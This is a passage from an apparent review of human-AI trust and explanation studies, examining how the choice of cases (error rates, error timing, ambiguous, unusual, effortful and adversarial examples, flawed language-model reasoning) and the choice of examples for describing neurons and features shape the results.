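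Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the packages explained much more of the variance than the introductions did. The difference is small for trust itself, where the packages explained 6.4% and the introductions added 5.4 percentage points. It is large for calibration, which they measured as the distance between a person's rating and a benchmark. They used six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy in that person's package. On average, the packages explained 30.6% of the variance in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introductions added only 3.2 points.

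Some of that 30.6% follows from the way the researchers measured calibration. Suppose everybody reports a trust of 70, whatever they see. If the AI is right on 75% of the cases in one package and 55% in another, ratings will be 5 points from the benchmark with the first and 15 with the second. The package then explains all of the variance in calibration, although nobody has reacted to the cases. If people instead matched their trust perfectly to their package's accuracy, the distance would be zero in every package, and the package would explain none of the variance.

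The researchers interpret the large share as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions in their package were, but the results for the general scale suggest otherwise. On that scale, the packages explained 0.2% of the variance in people's answers but 12.4% of the variance in calibration, so almost all of the 12.4% must come from differences between the benchmarks.

### Errors that anyone can recognise

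Researchers can test whether failures lower trust only if participants can see the failures. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) used handwritten digits. Participants saw the number a neural network had assigned to each digit and rated on a five-point scale whether it was correct. At the end, they answered eight questions about their trust in the system.

Half of the groups also saw an explanation made up of the three most similar digits in the training data and their labels. If the network had read a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation might show zeros that looked like sixes. The other groups saw three unrelated digits, so that the screens looked alike.

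The first experiment had 165 participants, in groups that saw errors in 3%, 30% or 60% of examples. The second had 184 participants and used 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. The network was right about 99% of the time, so the researchers had to collect errors from several training runs. Even the groups shown the fewest errors saw more than they would have in ordinary use.

Reported trust fell as the error share rose, but not in proportion. In the first experiment, it dropped sharply between 3% and 30%, then hardly changed between 30% and 60%. In the second, the group with an error share of 4%, or one mistake in 25 digits, reported the most confidence in the system and rated its overall correctness highest. The gap between this group and the others accounted for most of the error share's effect on the correctness rating.

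If this pattern holds for other tasks, studies with balanced samples measure trust at a share of errors where it has already levelled off. Participants might then rate a very good classifier much the same as a mediocre one, because the researchers show them the same share of errors from both.

In both experiments, explanations had no detectable effect on trust or on how much it fell as errors became more common. An earlier study by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, with 24 correct classifications and six wrong ones, had also found no effect of explanations on trust. These results are what we would expect if failures prompt general doubt. But it is also reasonable to trust a system less when it makes more mistakes, and a rating of the whole system can't show whether people know which outputs to reject. These participants clearly did know, because they rated correct classifications almost 5 out of 5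 and wrong ones less than 2 on average. That left little room for an explanation to help them find errors.

Explanations led people to rate individual errors as slightly more correct. In the first experiment, people rated wrong classifications 1.82 on average with an explanation and 1.62 without one. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Explanations had no detectable effect on ratings of correct classifications. Ford and colleagues suggest that the similar digits in the explanations showed people how the network reached its mistake, which made the mistake seem more acceptable.

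People also judged errors less harshly when they saw more of them. The average correctness rating for a wrong classification was 1.23 when 3% of the classifications they saw were wrong, and 1.99 when 60% were. Seeing more errors may have made people more lenient, but those in the 3% group saw only about one error each, and that error may have been unusually obvious.

Some errors probably damage trust more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while they used the AI that assessed plates of food. When participants understood an error and considered it reasonable for an AI, they showed less distrust afterwards. Errors that didn't fit the AI's other mistakes damaged trust more. One participant couldn't understand why the AI had failed to recognise a dessert after it had recognised several others.

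### Errors at the start or at the end

Researchers can also keep the errors the same and change only when they appear, so any difference in trust can't come from the number of errors.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether the timing of a system's errors affects trust, using pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Everyone saw the same pictures, labels and explanations, but the errors came either at the beginning or at the end. Among people who knew the subject, those who saw the errors first trusted the system significantly less than those who saw them last. Novices adjusted their trust as they observed the system.

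*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) looked at people's decisions instead of their trust ratings. Students checked whether a kitchen's staff followed rules such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. They had 30 cooking videos and an AI tool that searched the videos for particular actions and ingredients. Four of the rules involved things the AI recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified, such as pineapples. Some students started with the AI's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half saw explanations, which included the most relevant video segments and the AI's confidence in what it had detected. The analysis included 110 students.

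Students who started with the weaknesses made fewer mistakes about the rules, by about half a standard deviation (partial η² = 0.058). But they also underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at, by a similar margin (partial η² = 0.056). Explanations had no detectable effect on either result. They made students more confident when predicting the AI's output, but students were right only about 60% of the time with or without explanations.

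Nourani and colleagues conclude that students who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They didn't report separately how often students accepted correct and wrong search results, and the order of the rules had no detectable effect on how many searches students made. Students who started with the strengths also reached the hardest rules last, when they may have been tired.

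In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) questioned whether order matters much when people correct an AI's explanations. They ran two larger experiments with blurred photographs of people. A fictitious AI drew a box where it had supposedly found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured agreement by how much of the AI's box overlapped the participant's final one.

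In the first experiment, 359 people each judged the same 40 photographs, and the AI was right on 60% of them. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%.

Order had a clear effect on agreement only when the box was wrong and the face was hard to find, which was true of only eight of the 40 photographs. For these, agreement was 19% among people who saw most of the errors first and 24% in each of the other groups, a difference of again about half a standard deviation. Trust ratings were almost identical, at 3.06 out of 7 for people who saw most of the errors first, 3.13 for those who saw most of them last and 3.11 for the third group (p = 0.91).

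The second experiment had 354 participants and tested whether early failures have a lasting effect. In the first of two sessions, the AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group, so participants saw between eight and 24 errors. The researchers then pretended to update the AI and gave everybody the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. In that session, average agreement was 63%, 62% and 61% for the 40%, 60% and 80% groups respectively, and trust ratings didn't differ detectably either (p = 0.82).

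Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. The experiment had no group that continued without a supposed update, so early failures might still have a lasting effect when the model stays the same.

They also point out that in the kitchen experiment, participants chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the AI. A study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no effect of order on trust across several sessions, but Pesenti and colleagues object that it relied entirely on questionnaires.

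The findings on behaviour are compatible. In both the kitchen experiment and the first face experiment, people who saw failures early seemed less likely to go along with the AI's mistakes. The effect may have been broader in the kitchen experiment because participants had to watch videos to check the AI, whereas those in the face experiment could often find a face at a glance.

The findings on reported trust are harder to reconcile. Nearly everyone is good at recognising faces, so the arthropod experiment suggests that people who saw the errors first would report less trust. The first face experiment may have produced a different result because it measured trust only at the end, while the arthropod experiment measured it over time. By the end, people who had seen most of the errors first had just watched the AI perform well on 20 photographs.

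Researchers who compare explanations can avoid this problem by placing the errors at the same points in every condition. Buçinca and colleagues did this in a task where participants predicted the AI's output for 24 plates of food. The errors always came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, though the food varied. This makes the comparison fair, but every participant saw three correct outputs first, which may have made them all more trusting.

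### Do trust ratings predict performance?

Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Green and Chen that gave reason to doubt that people's opinions predict their performance. In that study, people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make their own decisions about the food, they found a similar problem with trust. The table compares the two kinds of explanation for the 65 participants who saw both. *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from the average accuracies.

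| | Similar examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| *d′* | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| *c* | −0.22 | −0.46 |

The differences in trust and in accuracy when the AI was wrong were both statistically significant, and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

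The ratings were still partly informative. People who saw either kind of explanation reported more trust than those who saw only the recommendation (3.56 compared with 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). But the ratings were misleading about which explanation was better at exposing errors.

One possible reason is that reported trust reflects how readily people accept the AI's advice better than it reflects how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice. With the ingredient lists, people accepted advice more readily but were worse at telling whether it was correct. Correll and colleagues' bar-exam experiment fits this explanation, because the extra information raised both reported trust and over-reliance. If trust ratings mainly track readiness to accept advice, a fall in trust after people see failures is evidence that they doubt the AI, but little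 evidence that they have learned to recognise its errors.

How often the AI is wrong in the chosen examples also affects whether trust appears to predict performance. In the food experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, the figures in the table imply that people made about 74% of decisions correctly with similar examples and 73% with ingredient lists, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the AI had been right more than about 83% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have made more correct decisions with ingredient lists, the explanation they trusted more, even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. The exact threshold is uncertain because the three-point difference in people's accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance.

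The first face experiment is a more recent case in which trust ratings did not reflect a change in behaviour. People who saw most of the errors at the start agreed less with wrong boxes on difficult photographs, but their trust ratings were no lower. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants were unaware of the effect. That may be true, but a difference on eight photographs is also unlikely to change someone's opinion of an AI after they have seen 40.

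Trust ratings would be more informative if researchers collected them after every case and compared the ratings for correct and wrong outputs. General doubt would lower both sets of ratings by about the same amount, whereas an explanation that exposed errors would mainly lower trust in the wrong outputs. Ventura and colleagues collected trust ratings after each of 15 skin lesions per person but averaged them over all the cases in their main analysis. Their data are public, so other researchers can check whether participants trusted the AI less when it was wrong.

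## What happens when the cases are ambiguous, unusual or adversarial?

People can see at a glance that an AI has misread a handwritten digit, but most can't tell whether it has misjudged a skin lesion. The effect of an error therefore depends on the case it occurs in. Researchers often divide cases into easy and hard ones, but a case can be hard for at least four reasons:

- **Ambiguous:** human raters disagree about the correct answer.
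- **Unusual:** the case is unlike the data the model learned from.
- **Laborious to check:** the case has one correct answer that almost anyone could find, but only with effort.
- **Adversarial:** somebody built or selected the case to make the model, or the person judging it, go wrong.

An explanation may help with one kind of difficulty and be useless for another. A photograph of a spider on its web is ambiguous if the possible labels include both "spider" and "spider web", but it isn't unusual. A large maze has only one way out, but finding it takes patience. An attacker can change the label a classifier gives an ordinary photograph by making alterations that people barely notice. A case can also be hard in several ways at once, since researchers who want a model to fail often start by looking for something unusual.

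### Ambiguous cases

In *Caution to the Exemplars* (2023), Leemann, Rong and colleagues tested whether ambiguous examples affect how much people trust a model. They showed 320 participants explanations of a model's outputs, using one dataset of images and one of tabular data. Some of the examples were ambiguous, while others had labels that human raters agreed on.

Clear examples raised trust when the explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, clear examples lowered trust by helping people notice that something was wrong. The effect of ambiguity also differed between the images and the tabular data.

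Clear examples probably make good explanations more reassuring and bad ones easier to spot, because people find it easier to judge the reasons for an answer when they know the answer. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a sharp photograph of a dog, and a heat map marks the dog's ears and snout. The viewer can see that the label is right and that the reasons make sense. If the map marks the fence behind the dog instead, the viewer can see that the reasons are absurd. In a blurry photograph of an animal that could be a dog or a wolf, the viewer might mistake the fence for a clue they had overlooked. A map of the ears would also be less reassuring, because the viewer couldn't tell whether the label was right.

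This account also fits Nourani and colleagues' finding that meaningless explanations reduced trust in an AI that labelled cats and dogs, which people recognise easily.

If this is right, a researcher who uses only ambiguous cases may find little difference between a good explanation and a bad one. Clear cases make the difference more visible, but with them, an explanation that looks plausible without being accurate could lead people to trust the model more than they should. For example, the explanation might mark the dog's ears when the classifier used the fence. Researchers can guard against both problems by showing every kind of explanation on both clear and ambiguous cases and reporting the results separately.

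Ambiguity also makes it harder to count errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly, and gave some of them similar photographs as an explanation. The researchers examined photographs that the classifier was unsure about and that this group had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable official labels. One photograph of a large spider on its web was officially labelled "spider web". If the classifier named the spider instead, a participant who agreed would be counted as over-reliant.

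Suppose a quarter of the AI answers that the official labels count as errors are sensible, and people accept 90% of these and 30% of the real errors. The measured over-reliance is then 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90%, or 45%. An explanation that halved acceptance of the real errors would reduce this figure only to about 34%, so the explanation would look half as effective as it was.

### Unusual cases

People can misjudge an unusual case even when it has a clear answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with a model's help.

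The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose flats so that both versions gave the same rounded price for almost all of them.

In the first experiment, participants learned about the model from ten flats and then judged twelve new ones. The first ten were ordinary. The eleventh was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the twelfth was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because it added the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers always showed these two last so that an obvious mistake wouldn't affect people's trust in the model on the ordinary flats.

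With the invented flat, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The results for the eleventh flat were less clear. People who saw the formula made larger errors, but they didn't stay detectably closer to the model's price. People with no model made the smallest errors.

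The model helped on the ordinary flats, but people would have done even better by copying its prices. People who saw the two-feature formula followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature formula's prices followed theirs. A study with only ordinary flats would not have shown the harm that transparency did on the unusual flat.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat's odd combination of rooms. A third experiment supported this idea. Participants estimated all twelve prices on their own before they learned about the model. The formula then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms.

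Another possible reason was that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's price before they saw it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who knew the two-feature formula could guess quite accurately, so for a flat that the model overpriced, the guess on their screen was much too high. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead.

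The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used two invented flats, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should take into account. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse on both flats (p < 0.001), so the guess on the screen can't fully explain the earlier result. With the warning, people made better estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference (p = 0.996 for one flat and p = 0.10 for the other).

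These results fit the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms. But the researchers showed the warning only for flats that the model overpriced, so it may have worked partly by making people doubt the model. They could have tested this by also showing a warning for some flats that the model priced correctly.

The four experiments tested only three unusual flats, and the model overpriced all three for the same reason. People might respond differently to flats that are unusual in other ways.

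The invented flats were also adversarial, because the researchers designed them to exploit a weakness in the model. They knew about the weakness because they could read the formula, which they point out is an advantage of transparent models. The formula helped experts who were looking for a flaw, but not people trying to price a flat.

### Cases that take effort to check

The pricing formula gave people more to read without pointing them to the mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether an explanation helps depends on whether it makes mistakes easier to find. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

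Five studies with 731 participants used mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. In the largest mazes, the highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this figure is in log-odds, as its size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path. The path made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes. It may have helped a little in the medium ones, where the estimate was 0.92 in the same direction, but the interval included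 zero.

In the small mazes, people could find the exit themselves and didn't need an explanation. In the large ones, following the highlighted path and checking it for walls was much quicker than solving the maze. People also made more accurate decisions in the large mazes when they saw the path. If the path had only made them doubt the AI, they would probably have been less accurate, because the AI was right on four out of five mazes.

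In the second study, another 170 people saw the path in words, such as "left, up, right". These directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step through the maze. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path in both medium and large mazes, and no different from over-reliance with no explanation.

A small exploratory study made the AI's mistakes very easy to see. If the AI's path went through a wall, the rest of the path turned blue. Fifteen people used this version on large mazes, and none accepted a wrong exit. They made only about 45 decisions in total, but the difference from the other groups was large.

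In a study of 114 people, participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, 76 participants placed a higher financial value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments often found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a text has to read the text anyway, so reading the AI's argument saves little work. The same explanation could therefore look useful or useless depending on how much work the cases take.

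The way the researchers selected mazes also sharpened the difference between small and large ones. They asked six people to solve the mazes without an AI, then removed any small maze that somebody got wrong and any medium or large one that everybody solved. This made sense for testing their theory, but a random set of mazes would probably have shown a less clear pattern.

The biggest limitation of the maze studies is that their explanations were unusually good evidence of whether a suggestion was correct. Correct suggestions always came with a valid path, and wrong ones with a path through a wall. Real explanations rarely reveal errors so reliably, since a system that could colour its own illegal steps blue could also avoid them. The studies therefore show that explanations can reduce over-reliance under favourable conditions, but not how often real explanations do.

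### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary errors with errors they had caused deliberately. Of the 320 people they recruited online, about half judged everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The others judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds, which most people can't tell apart.

For each set, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial ones. They made each adversarial image by repeatedly making tiny changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph until the classifier mislabelled it. They needed a fairly strong attack because saving the image as a JPEG often undid the effect of weaker ones. The changes were still usually hard to see.

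Each participant judged 30 of these images and didn't know that some were adversarial. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups saw one additional explanation:

- a heat map made with GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation (EP), two methods for finding the regions that influenced the classifier
- a placebo map of the most eye-catching object, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment
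- the three most similar training photographs from the category that the classifier had chosen

The table shows how often people judged the label correctly. The figures for adversarial images are calculated from the published averages, assuming these images made up a third of what each group saw. For similar photographs on ImageNet, this calculation gives 75%, as the paper reports.

| Participants saw | ImageNet, AI right | ImageNet, AI wrong | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, AI right | Dogs, AI wrong | Dogs, adversarial |
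|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 71% | 75.1% | 41.7% | 68% |
| GradCAM map | 89.1% | 59.4% | 70% | 77.9% | 39.5% | 65% |
| EP map | 86.7% | 60.3% | 75% | 79.0% | 32.5% | 59% |
| Placebo map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 72% | 71.2% | 46.2% | 67% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 75% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 58% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs worked best overall. They helped people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, whether the error was natural or adversarial. In one example, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and photographs of lorikeets showed a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater didn't have. Eleven machine-learning researchers who took the same test also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%), though this is a very small group.

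When the images were of dogs, showing people similar photographs made them worse at catching the classifier's errors. If the classifier confuses two breeds that look almost identical, photographs of the wrong breed will seem to confirm its answer. The EP maps had a similar effect, perhaps because they marked a part of the dog without showing what distinguished its breed. Over all the dog images, people who saw either the photographs or the maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score.

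On natural dog photographs, people who saw the placebo map rejected wrong labels most often (46.2% of them), but they also rejected correct labels most often. Discrimination (*d′*) was between 0.35 and 0.50 in all five groups, a range small enough to be due to chance. The placebo map had apparently made people more doubtful, while the EP maps and similar photographs made them more accepting. Nguyen and colleagues likewise attribute the placebo's success in catching errors to its poor quality, which led people to reject more labels.

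In the table, people caught more adversarial errors than natural ones in every group and for both sets of images. With only the confidence score, they rejected about 68% of the wrong labels on adversarial dog photographs, but 41.7% of those on natural ones. A likely reason is that the attacks alter ordinary photographs to fool the classifier, and people can still see what the photographs show. Natural errors often occur because the photograph is cluttered, the object is partly hidden or the official label is debatable, which makes the image harder for people too.

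Later work tried to fix the problem with look-alikes. *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of an elegant tern that a classifier mistakes for a Caspian tern. Someone who sees only photographs of Caspian terns may conclude that the classifier is right, because the birds look so similar. The researchers therefore also show photographs from other categories that the classifier rates as likely, so that people can compare them.

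### Flawed reasoning from language models

With language models, researchers can leave the input unchanged and put the errors in the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues did this with step-by-step reasoning about moral questions in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They took 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, and had GPT-4V write a sound chain of reasoning to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. Each scenario had one version with the verdict that matched its official label and one with the opposite verdict.

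They then inserted an error into some of the chains by removing an important step (omission), making one step conflict with another (contradiction), or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the description (hallucination). Two annotators confirmed that the intended error was present in 95.8% of the chains they checked.

Each of the 800 participants saw only one scenario, so nobody could become suspicious after a run of errors. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

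| Error in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed most omissions, probably because they had to notice something that wasn't there. The researchers acknowledge that some may have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating. When people missed an error of any kind, they reported about as much trust as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23).

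People were much more likely to report an error when the verdict was wrong, meaning that it didn't match the official label. In chains with a contradiction, the share who reported an error rose from 55% with correct verdicts to 82% with wrong ones. A study that used only wrong verdicts would therefore make people look much better at spotting contradictions. But the share who reported an error in sound reasoning also rose, from 4% to 27%. As a result, the gap between contradictory and sound chains grew only from 51 percentage points to 55, and the gap between chains with omissions and sound chains shrank from 27 points to 21. Wrong verdicts seem to have made people readier to report an error, without making them clearly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

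Some of the 27% may have been right, however. A chain of reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict may be flawed even if the researchers didn't insert an error. The official labels also reflect a group of raters' opinions on moral questions, on which people can reasonably disagree.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cautious chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56 for the cautious tone and 2.70 for the other two. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people examine the reasoning less carefully.

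That may be right, but these percentages appear to include the sound chains, because they are too low to be averages over the flawed ones alone. A confident tone could have made people less willing to report errors in any chain, sound or flawed. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real errors, but not necessarily that they became worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones.

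When the researchers gave AI models the same task, omissions were again the hardest errors to detect. The wording of the question made a large difference. The models detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with false alarms on sound chains at 20% in both cases. The list therefore improved discrimination, raising *d′* from about 0.3 to 1.6. When asked specifically about missing steps, the models detected 90% of omissions, but false alarms rose to 50%, so *d′* was lower than with the list, at about 1.3.

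### What typical and adversarial samples can show

Researchers can estimate an explanation's average benefit in use from a random sample of typical cases. An adversarial sample can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The two kinds of sample can lead to very different conclusions, as Nguyen and colleagues' dog photographs show.

Across all the dog images in the experiment, people who saw similar photographs were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people who saw only the confidence score. The researchers then estimated each group's accuracy on a natural mix of dog photographs. They had already sorted the natural images into six types, based on whether the classifier was right and how confident it was, and they weighted each type by how common it is in the full collection. On this estimate, people who saw similar photographs were the most accurate,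 at 82.9%. Similar photographs were also the only explanation that did better than a simple rule of accepting the classifier's label whenever its confidence was high enough, which was right 81.1% of the time.

The ranking changed mainly because of images that the classifier labels correctly and with high confidence, which make up about 71% of natural dog photographs. People who saw similar photographs accepted 97.5% of the labels for these images, compared with 86.7% for people who saw only the confidence score. Each acceptance rate comes from about 120 judgements, so the estimated average is less precise than it looks.

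Researchers couldn't do the same calculation for the adversarial images, because those have no natural frequency. How often a classifier is attacked depends on who wants to fool it. The results for the adversarial dog images show that similar photographs can lead people to accept wrong labels, which matters to anyone who expects attacks, but they don't establish that similar photographs do more harm than good.

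A typical sample can miss rare failures. If an explanation misleads people on one case in a hundred, a random sample of 20 cases has an 82% chance of including no such case. Even drawing a new sample for each participant may not help much, because a rare failure has little effect on an average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom to see clearly how the formula affected people's judgement.

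A case that is hard for the model may be easy for the viewer. In the image experiment, people caught more of the adversarial errors than the natural ones, which suggests that people who can handle adversarial samples can't necessarily handle other cases. Researchers who want a worst case for people have to look for errors that people find convincing, such as when a model confuses two similar breeds.

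Researchers can also use both kinds of sample to answer different parts of a question. Park and colleagues found that people often miss omissions when these are inserted as errors, but inserted errors couldn't show how common omissions are. The researchers therefore collected reasoning that six models had written for 200 scenarios, without inserting any errors. Omissions were the most common error in that sample, so people's failure to notice them matters more in practice.

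## Does the choice of examples matter for explanations of a model's internal parts?

Researchers who describe a model's internal components choose examples twice, first to write the description and then to test it. If they use the examples that activate a component most strongly both times, the description can look accurate even though it fits only a small part of what the component does.

### Writing and testing a description

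A neuron in a neural network produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study features, which are directions in the model's internal activity (roughly, combinations of neurons). They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

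To describe a neuron or feature, researchers usually run a large collection of inputs through the model, pick those with the highest activations, and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can also skip the words and use the inputs themselves as the explanation. They then test whether somebody who has only the explanation can predict the activations for new inputs. For text, there are three common tests:

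- **Simulation:** a language model reads the description and predicts the activation at every word of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
- **Detection:** a language model reads the description and several passages, and picks out the passages on which the feature fires.
- **Fuzzing:** the researchers mark some words in each passage, and a language model judges from the description whether those words really activate the feature.

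Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed detection and fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, partly because these tests are at least five times cheaper than simulation and so can cover more passages.

### A feature that seems to mean "years"

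Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of the million passages in a collection. Of these, 200 contain a year, such as 1848, including the 100 with the strongest activations. A language model given only those 100 passages will probably describe the feature as "years".

If researchers test this description on the strongest passages, it catches every one. In a random draw of activating passages, it catches 20%.

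The passages on which the feature doesn't fire also affect the score. Suppose 5% of them contain a year, and researchers run a detection test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The scorer takes the description literally and answers "fires" whenever a passage contains a year.

| Activating passages | Non-activating passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | Random | 97.5% |
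| Random | Random | 57.5% |
| The strongest | All contain a year | 50% |
| Random | All contain a year | 10% |

The same description of the same feature can therefore look almost perfect or far worse than guessing.

Like a balanced sample of AI advice, this test changes how common each kind of case is. When both halves are random, the scorer answers "fires" for 20 activating passages and 5 others, so 80% of those answers are right. In the full collection, about 50,000 passages contain a year and the feature fires on only 200 of them, so only 0.4% would be right. The explanation "years" is therefore much too broad, and it is also too narrow because it misses 800 of the activating passages. The feature might respond instead to accounts of battles, some of which mention the year.

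### The collection can change the apparent meaning

Even the examples that activate a neuron most strongly depend on where researchers look for them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

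The researchers searched four collections of sentences and looked at the ten in each that activated a neuron most strongly. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Searching only one collection would have produced a single clear but probably misleading description of each neuron.

They also checked whether people see patterns in any set of sentences. Two annotators independently judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a randomly chosen direction in BERT's activity, which there was no reason to think was meaningful. This comparison works like a placebo explanation, and it suggests that a clear pattern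 in the strongest examples is weak evidence that a neuron represents that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns arise largely because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and similar. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's activity, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction in each collection.

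The sentences that activated neurons most strongly were also often unusual. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. However, removing these sentences didn't eliminate the illusion.

Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but only 1.9% across all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

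### What happens with less extreme examples

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) kept the image collection the same and varied how extreme the test images were. The experiment had more than 1,900 participants and covered 767 neurons or similar units from nine vision models. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new images activated it more.

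When the test images also came from the extremes, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers repeated the experiment for two of the models with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, keeping the explanatory images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only 1% of images activate the unit more strongly. It fell almost to chance for participants who saw synthetic images, which a program had generated to activate the unit as much as possible.

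The units that were easiest to interpret on extreme images weren't necessarily easy on other images, so researchers can't assume that the descriptions that do best on extreme images are also the most reliable on others.

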